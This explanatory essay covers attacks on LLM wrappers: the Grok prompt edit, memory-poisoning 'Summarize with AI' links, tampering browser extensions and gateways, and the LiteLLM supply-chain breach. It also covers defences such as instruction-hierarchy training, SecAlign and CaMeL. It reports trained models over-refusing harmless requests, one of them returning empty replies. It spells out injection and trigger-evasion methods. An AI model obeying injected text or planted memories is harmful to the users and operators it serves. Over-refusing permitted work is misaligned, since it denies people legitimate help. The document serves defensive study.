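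Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that the person who changed Grok's prompt had bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised extra checks on employees' prompt changes and a team to watch for problems around the clock, and it began publishing Grok's system prompts. In February, xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change when Grok briefly censored some sources.

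xAI didn't say who had made the May edit, as Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) pointed out, so outsiders couldn't check the company's description of it as "unauthorised". If that description is accurate, one person was able to change the answers of a widely used chatbot without anyone else's approval.

People noticed the Grok edit because the answers were so out of place. A more careful edit might apply only to questions on the chosen topic, where a slanted answer would look ordinary. Even after the Grok edit became public, its effects were hard to trace. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) covered replies in which Grok questioned the Holocaust's death toll, and at the time xAI hadn't clarified whether the same edit caused them.

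Subtle changes to a prompt are hard to detect because a model's answers vary anyway. Suppose a shopping assistant recommends one brand of kettle in 25% of its answers, and someone edits the prompt to raise this to 40%. Each customer sees one reasonable recommendation. An observer would need about 150 answers from before the edit and 150 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by the usual statistical standard. Few people collect answers from a product they have no reason to suspect.

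### Buttons and browser extensions

Many chat products have a memory, in which the wrapper saves preferences and facts from a user's earlier conversations and adds them to later prompts. A website may be able to influence what the wrapper saves about a user, even though it can't edit the system prompt. A false entry can affect answers long after the conversation that created it.

Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that used "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites to try to plant advertisements in AI assistants' memory. Each button links to an assistant, and the web address contains text that fills the assistant's input box when the user clicks. The text requests a summary, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant follows the instruction, it saves the company's advertisement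 as if it were the user's own preference.

This is a form of prompt injection in which the text arrives in the user's part of the prompt. The wrapper labels it as the user's input, although the website's owner wrote it. Separating user messages from retrieved web pages more clearly wouldn't help, because the text is already mislabeled.

Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners could add such prompts by installing a ready-made plugin, marketed as a way to gain visibility in AI answers.

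Microsoft counted companies' attempts to plant recommendations, but did not measure how many succeeded or how many users received worse advice as a result. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as an executive who chooses a supplier on a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. Microsoft also sells security software that can search for these links.

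Software on the user's device can interfere without the user clicking anything. A browser extension is a small program that adds features to a web browser, and many extensions need permission to read and change the pages a user visits. An extension with access to a chat product's page could add a sentence to the user's message as the user sends it, then remove that sentence from the display. It could also change the reply. The wrapper's server would receive what looked like an ordinary message from a logged-in user, so checks on the server could not easily detect the tampering.

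### Gateways between the wrapper and the model

Some wrappers send their prompts through a gateway, also called a router, instead of directly to a model's developer. A gateway accepts requests in one format and forwards them to any of several providers, which lets an application switch models without new code. The gateway has to receive the whole prompt in readable form to do this, along with the API key used to bill the request. Encryption protects the connections on either side of the gateway but not the text inside it.

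A dishonest gateway can therefore change both the prompt and the model's output. If Larkfield used one, the gateway could replace the model's correct answer about a guarantee with a request to run the refund tool. Larkfield's ownership and price checks would limit the loss to the customer's own order. Programming assistants are more exposed because their tools can often run commands on a developer's computer.

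*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues. Nine routers (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls, and 18 (about 4%) misused credentials that passed through them. Most routers did neither, but users can't readily tell which ones are safe.

Testing a gateway before using it gives limited reassurance. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a gateway can tamper only when it detects a trigger, such as a particular tool name or keyword, or after a set number of requests. If the trigger occurs in a share q of ordinary requests, the chance that n random test requests all miss it is

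(1 − q)ⁿ.

If one request in a thousand triggers the tampering, 1,000 tests will miss it 37% of the time. An attacker who can guess what the tests look like can choose a trigger that never appears in them. A gateway that only copies passwords from the traffic doesn't change the output, so testing the answers can't reveal it.

### The LiteLLM compromise

An honest operator can also run a compromised gateway. LiteLLM is open-source gateway software that many AI applications include. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software packages.

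LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer traced the breach to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran on its own code (Dholakia and Jaff, *Security Townhall Updates*, 2026). Attackers had compromised Trivy, and LiteLLM's automated build system, which wasn't restricted to a known safe version, installed it. The scanner ran in the same environment as the credentials for publishing new releases, so the attackers could use them to upload packages directly to PyPI. They didn't have to change LiteLLM's public source code, so a developer who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong.

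The malicious versions searched for passwords and other credentials and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack, adds in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware could spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that run applications together. A bug in the malware may have given the attackers away. According to *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*, by the security vendor Trend Micro, the bug made the malware start copies of itself until the computer crashed.

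Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and received its first report only after 79 minutes.

During that time, users downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times, or about 780 times a minute. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations automatically took the newest version. There were probably far fewer victims than downloads, because automated systems can install the same package many times a day. The attack did not affect customers who used LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-to-run copy of the software with fixed components.

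None of these accounts describes the malware changing prompts or answers, but the attackers had put code inside the gateway program, which could have let them do so.

### What a wrapper stores

The malware's targets show why attackers might choose a wrapper even if they have no interest in the model. It looked for cloud accounts, database passwords and the keys that administrators use to log in to servers. A wrapper needs many such credentials because it connects the model to other systems. Larkfield's server might hold the following:

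| Stored item | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Key for the model's API | Run other requests at Larkfield's expense |
| Database password | Read every customer's orders and address |
| Payment credentials | Issue refunds without the refund tool's checks |
| Conversation logs | Read what customers told the assistant |
| Permission to edit the system prompt | Change the assistant's answers to all customers |

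Stealing these items is worse than controlling the model through prompt injection. An injected delivery note can only make the model request a refund, and Larkfield's code still checks the order and the amount, but a thief with the payment credentials can bypass those checks.

Older kinds of software flaws can expose the same items. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) cites an advisory for CVE-2026-42208, an SQL injection flaw in LiteLLM's API key verification. Unlike prompt injection, this flaw had a known, reliable fix.

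Mercor, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, confirmed a breach after the LiteLLM attack. The attackers got in through LiteLLM and may have exposed company and user data, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of this data. The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM* reported that a Mercor spokesperson said the company had moved quickly to contain the incident but did not immediately respond to questions about Lapsus$'s claim.

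## How wrappers can be made safer

Larkfield's false memo worked because the model misjudged who had written it and no code checked whether the kettle was faulty. Training can make this misjudgement less likely, and ordinary code can limit the damage when it happens. The wrapper also needs the same protections as other important software, since an attacker who can edit the prompt or steal the payment credentials doesn't have to deceive the model.

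### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues compared the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with administrator rights. They proposed training models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message, and the user's message priority over retrieved text.

A model that ignored everyone but the operator would be useless, so "The Instruction Hierarchy" describes two kinds of training example. For harmless instructions, a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" is split into pieces that are placed at different levels of authority, and the model is trained to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For conflicting instructions, the model is mostly trained to give the answer it would have given without the lower-level text.

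After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to requests for its system prompt improved by 63%, and its resistance to jailbreaks by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. But it also became more likely to refuse innocent questions about its instructions and harmless requests that looked like attacks.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe a newer version of this training at OpenAI, and state the rule as an equation. Let B be the set of acceptable replies, which at first contains every possible reply. The roles are then taken in order, from system to developer, user and tool. If C is the set of replies that satisfy a role's instructions, then

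B becomes B ∩ C if the two sets have a reply in common, and otherwise stays the same.

Larkfield's system prompt forbids discussing other customers. If a customer asks for an answer in Spanish, B shrinks to Spanish replies that don't discuss other customers. If she asks about her neighbour's order, no reply satisfies both her and the shop, so B stays as it was. If she made both requests in one message, the equation, read literally, would drop her request for Spanish too, so a model should apply it to each instruction separately.

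The training tasks are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, so when the model being trained fails, it has usually ranked the instructions wrongly. For each task, an attacking model gets a limited number of tries to write a message that makes the trained model break the rule, and a short program scores the replies. As the trained model improves, the attacker has to find better messages.

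Some tasks reverse the situation, for example by stating that a password is not confidential, so that refusing counts as a failure. Without these tasks, the model resisted slightly more attacks (95.7% instead of 94.1%), but its average score for handling harmless requests fell from 95.0% to 83.1%.

Across 16 benchmarks, the training raised GPT-5-Mini's average resistance from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score rose from 44% to 100% on a fixed set of prompt injections from OpenAI, but only from 88% to 91% on the public benchmark CyberSecEval 2. The model also became somewhat worse in ordinary use. Its answers beat those of an older model, o1, in 66% of comparisons, down from 71%, and a measure of how much users like its style also fell.

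Fixed attacks are a weak test, so Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and revise their attempts as they went. Those who succeeded split a bounty, usually $510. Participants succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against the trained version, and 7.1% when a second copy of the trained model checked the replies. The last drop, from 31 successes in 265 assignments to 19 in 268, may be due to chance, since a difference this large would occur about 7% of the time even if the check had no effect. The bounty discouraged participants from sharing methods, whereas real attackers can publish what works.

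Models do much worse when the ranking of instructions is unfamiliar. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of authority. A tag beside each instruction gave its level, and none of the conflicts was disguised as an attack. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 42.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for its predecessor GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

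The models were more reliable on any single instruction than these scores suggest. A model had to satisfy every winning instruction to pass, and the coding tasks had six on average. A model that got each one right 90% of the time would pass only 0.9⁶, or 53%, of such tasks. But the ranking itself also caused errors. On coding tasks, accuracy was between 6.8 and 24.1 points lower with 12 levels and up to 11 conflicts than with six levels and no conflicts. GPT-5.4 lost 8.4 points when the researchers changed only the notation, from ranks in which 1 is highest to scores in which the largest number wins.

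Larkfield needs only a few levels, but a company assistant might have to rank managers, staff, contractors and several kinds of document. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains a model on five levels and reports that it handles conflicts better than a model trained the standard way, with far fewer extra refusals. Shorter rankings are not fully reliable either. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) cites three evaluations that found the hierarchy brittle in commercial models.

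The ranking also depends on correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a model give more weight to any text with a privileged marker, so a labelling mistake in the wrapper becomes a security flaw. Larkfield makes this kind of mistake by putting the order record in the user's part of the prompt, where a customer's delivery note has the same authority as an employee's question.

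### Separating data from instructions

*StruQ* (2024) uses two categories instead of a ranking. The wrapper puts trusted instructions in one part of the prompt and untrusted data in another, and the model learns to follow only instructions in the trusted part. The wrapper also has to stop untrusted text from producing the markers that separate the parts, or an attacker could end the data part early.

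*SecAlign* (2024) trains the model on this format with pairs of answers. In an example from *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025), the instruction is to give a recipe, and the data contains the word "omelette" followed by a question about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is an omelette recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga.

Let x be the prompt, y₊ the preferred answer and y₋ the rejected one. The model being trained assigns an answer the probability π(y | x), and a frozen copy of the original model assigns it π₀(y | x). For each pair, training reduces

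−log σ(β[log(π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x))]).

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. When training starts, π and π₀ are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the recipe and halves that of the yoga answer, the bracket is log 4. With β = 1, the loss falls to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

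Chen and colleagues found that SecAlign could badly damage a large model. During training, SecAlign always put the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In many working products, the last instruction is the user's request. In one test, a user asked an assistant to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, and the model returned an empty reply.

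To remedy this, they put about half of the injections at the beginning. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.3 70B. AgentDojo tests assistants that use tools, and WASP tests assistants that navigate websites.

| | Original model | Trained, injection always last | Trained, position varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed | 59.8% | 15.5% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
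| WASP tasks completed | 62.2% | 48.6% | 59.5% |
| WASP attacks that fully succeeded | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |

The middle column has the fewest successful attacks on AgentDojo, partly because a model that returns empty replies can't be hijacked. A low attack rate is therefore little evidence of safety unless the model still completes its tasks.

The source of the example answers also mattered. Both trained versions in the table learned from answers written by the original Llama model. When the researchers used answers from the stronger GPT-5 instead, 7.7% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded rather than 1.9%. They suggest this was because part of the training went into imitating GPT-5's style.

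Chen and colleagues released their trained models publicly and describe the work as a first step rather than a solution. Their method assumes that the user is honest, the attacker controls only the outside data, and the wrapper labels that data correctly. The first two assumptions may not hold at Larkfield, because the customer may be the attacker and she writes both the chat message and the delivery note.

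This kind of training also concerns instructions, but the false memo contained a false fact as well. A model could ignore the memo's order to pay a refund and still rely on its claim that a supervisor had found the kettle faulty. When the customer later asked for her money back, the model might correctly apply the shop's refund rule to this false information.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

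Developers can design a wrapper so that some mistakes by the model have no effect. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends restricting assistants so that they can't carry out arbitrary tasks. This makes them less useful but easier to secure.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that applies the idea to assistants that use tools. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection in the two and a half years before CaMeL.

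Suppose a Larkfield employee asks whether the kettle in order 4471 has a guarantee, and the order contains the false memo. A wrapper with a design like CaMeL would work as follows.

1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a list of tools, but not the order. It writes a short program that fetches the order, takes the product's name, looks up the guarantee and displays the result.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
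3. If a step involves understanding free text, a second model reads it. This model has no tools, and its answer goes back into the program as a value. The planning model never receives it.
4. The software records the source of every value.
5. Before each tool call, the software compares those sources with the rules for that tool, and then allows the call, blocks it or asks the employee.

The planning model wrote the program without a refund step and finished it before any model read the memo, so the memo can't add a refund, however convincing it is. This protection comes from the program's structure and doesn't depend on a model's trained resistance to injected instructions, which has to be measured and can fail on new wording.

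If S(a) is the set of sources behind a value a, then a value computed from a and b has the sources

S(a) ∪ S(b).

A reply that combines the shop's guarantee terms with a phrase from the delivery note would therefore have two sources, the shop and the customer. Larkfield could let the wrapper display such a reply but not use it to decide on a payment.

Refund requests are harder. When the employee asks the assistant to refund the order if the kettle arrived faulty, the program must contain a refund step that depends on whether it did. The second model might read the memo and report that a supervisor confirmed the fault, but Larkfield's code could reject that value because its source is still the customer. The table gives a possible set of rules for the refund tool.

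| What the refund depends on | Accepted source | Check in ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Order number | Customer's login or employee's request | That person may request refunds on this order |
| Amount | Price in the shop's database | All refunds on the order together stay within the price |
| Delivery date | Courier's record | No more than 30 days ago |
| Fault | Inspection record or employee's confirmation | The customer's own text is not enough |

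The shop's code already checked the owner and the price, but it did not add up refunds, so it would have paid £38 twice. The 30-day limit was only in the system prompt, although ordinary code can compare two dates. Larkfield could add every check in this table without adopting the rest of CaMeL, if its code gets these values from the shop's own records instead of from the model.

Under the last rule, a customer with a cracked lid would have to wait for someone to confirm the claim. If each confirmation takes £6 of staff time and always catches false claims, checking £38 refunds saves money only when more than 6/38, or about 16%, of claims are false. Larkfield might reasonably pay small claims automatically and watch for a sudden rise in their number.

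Other tools need similar checks. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend protections at the prompt, model, application and network levels. On their concert website, the system prompt contained a list of permitted addresses, which Llama did not follow. The same list would have blocked the forbidden request if it had been in the code that fetches addresses.

CaMeL doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a company could use the design with a rented model. But someone has to write the rules for each tool, and some requests don't fit the design. In the landlord example, the assistant can plan to read the notice and change the payment, but the new amount has to come from the notice. The wrapper can keep the recipient fixed and ask the tenant to confirm the amount, but it can't verify that the notice is genuine. If the tenant asks the assistant to do whatever the notice requires, the assistant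 can't write a complete plan before reading the notice.

CaMeL's programming language is another weakness. Its plans use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python, such as its error handling, prevent strong guarantees about where information can flow. For example, if a program stops with an error whenever a customer's balance is negative, anyone who sees it stop learns something about the balance, even though the program never sent the balance to them.

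### Managing the wrapper as security-critical software

A system prompt can change a product's behaviour as much as its code can, so engineers can manage it like code by keeping every version, recording who changed what, and requiring a second person to approve each change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list approval workflows, audit logs and separation of duties among defences against insiders. These measures are accepted practice in software engineering, but researchers have not tested them on prompts.

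The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt supports reviewing prompt changes, but it also shows that a review process can be bypassed, as xAI's was. Review works as a security control only if the production system rejects every prompt that lacks a recorded approval, even an urgent change by a senior engineer.

The evidence for testing each new version is stronger. In Litvak's phishing experiment, the choice of system prompt determined whether GPT-4o-mini blocked almost all phishing emails or almost none. A reviewer can't predict an effect like that by reading the new wording. Larkfield could keep a few hundred old conversations, including some attacks, and run them through every new version before release.

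If a wrapper has a rewriter, it should log both the original and the revised prompt. The argument for this rests on examples rather than measurements. Baum and Villasenor, for instance, used revised prompts to trace bias to the image model. Engineers investigating a wrong refund would need both prompts to see whether the rewriter had turned a customer's claim into a fact. These logs contain private conversations, so the operator has to restrict who can read them and delete them after a reasonable time.

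The LiteLLM attack is evidence that locking package versions helps, because it did not affect the official container image, whose components were locked. An operator can get similar protection by locking each package to an exact version and checking the file's cryptographic fingerprint. But a locked package keeps its flaws, such as LiteLLM's SQL injection flaw, until someone updates it. Waiting briefly before each update gives others time to discover a malicious release, though it also delays urgent repairs.

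A package can cause a breach even if nobody has tampered with it. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) mentions a fault in open-source software used by ChatGPT that exposed users' names, email addresses and payment details. An operator therefore needs a list of the packages in its product, so it can quickly check whether a newly reported flaw affects the product.

A wrapper can protect credentials by keeping them out of prompts, because a model can't repeat a key it never received. The program that runs the tool can hold the key and add it after the model requests the call.

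An operator that keeps credentials out of its prompts and enforces its limits in code can publish the prompts with little risk. Users can then check which rules apply to them, and outsiders can notice when a rule changes. Publishing the prompts would not by itself have prevented the edit to Grok, because nobody outside the company can tell whether the server is using the published text. A published system prompt also does not show what a rewriter or a gateway does to each request.

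### What belongs in the model and what in the wrapper

Developers could instead train the model to do more of the wrapper's work. Wallace and colleagues found that training a model to follow a ranking of instructions protected it much better than stating the same ranking in the system prompt. In some tests, combining the two worked best.

Extra protections in the wrapper can also become less useful as the model improves. Guo and colleagues tried several, including repeating the operator's instructions after the user's message and having a second model rewrite the reply. These made the original GPT-5-Mini more resistant with only a small loss of ability. With the trained version, small gains in resistance came with larger losses of ability, and some protections reduced both resistance and ability. But checking the trained model's output still helped against an automated attacker that kept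 learning from its failures.

Retraining a model changes its behaviour in every product that uses it, so a mistake like SecAlign's would affect them all. Yang and colleagues note that platforms therefore have good reason not to retrain a model for one application. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it and has to wait for the developer to do so.

Wrappers are also quicker to correct than models, because retraining a model requires new examples, computing time and another round of tests. Their rules are easier to check too, because an operator can read the system prompt, but nobody can tell which rules a model has learned by reading its weights.

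Training can teach a model general skills while the system prompt supplies specific rules. Guo and colleagues trained the model to obey higher-ranking instructions but left the detailed safety policy in the system prompt. With that policy, the trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of a set of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini. An operator can still read and edit the policy, but its effect depends on the model's training. Larkfield could likewise rely on training to distinguish a customer's claims from the shop's instructions, put its tone and product advice in the system prompt, and enforce refund limits in code.

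Whether to use a separate model to rewrite image requests depends on how much the operator values being able to inspect the rewritten prompt. An image model that understands short requests doesn't need a rewriter, and removing it leaves one fewer model that an attacker could influence and one fewer place where a label could get lost. But it also removes the revised prompt, so if the image model drew only young white men for "a successful person", researchers would have no intermediate text to examine. A developer could keep some of the ability to inspect by training the model to write a description before it draws and showing that description to the user, but would then have to test whether the picture follows it.
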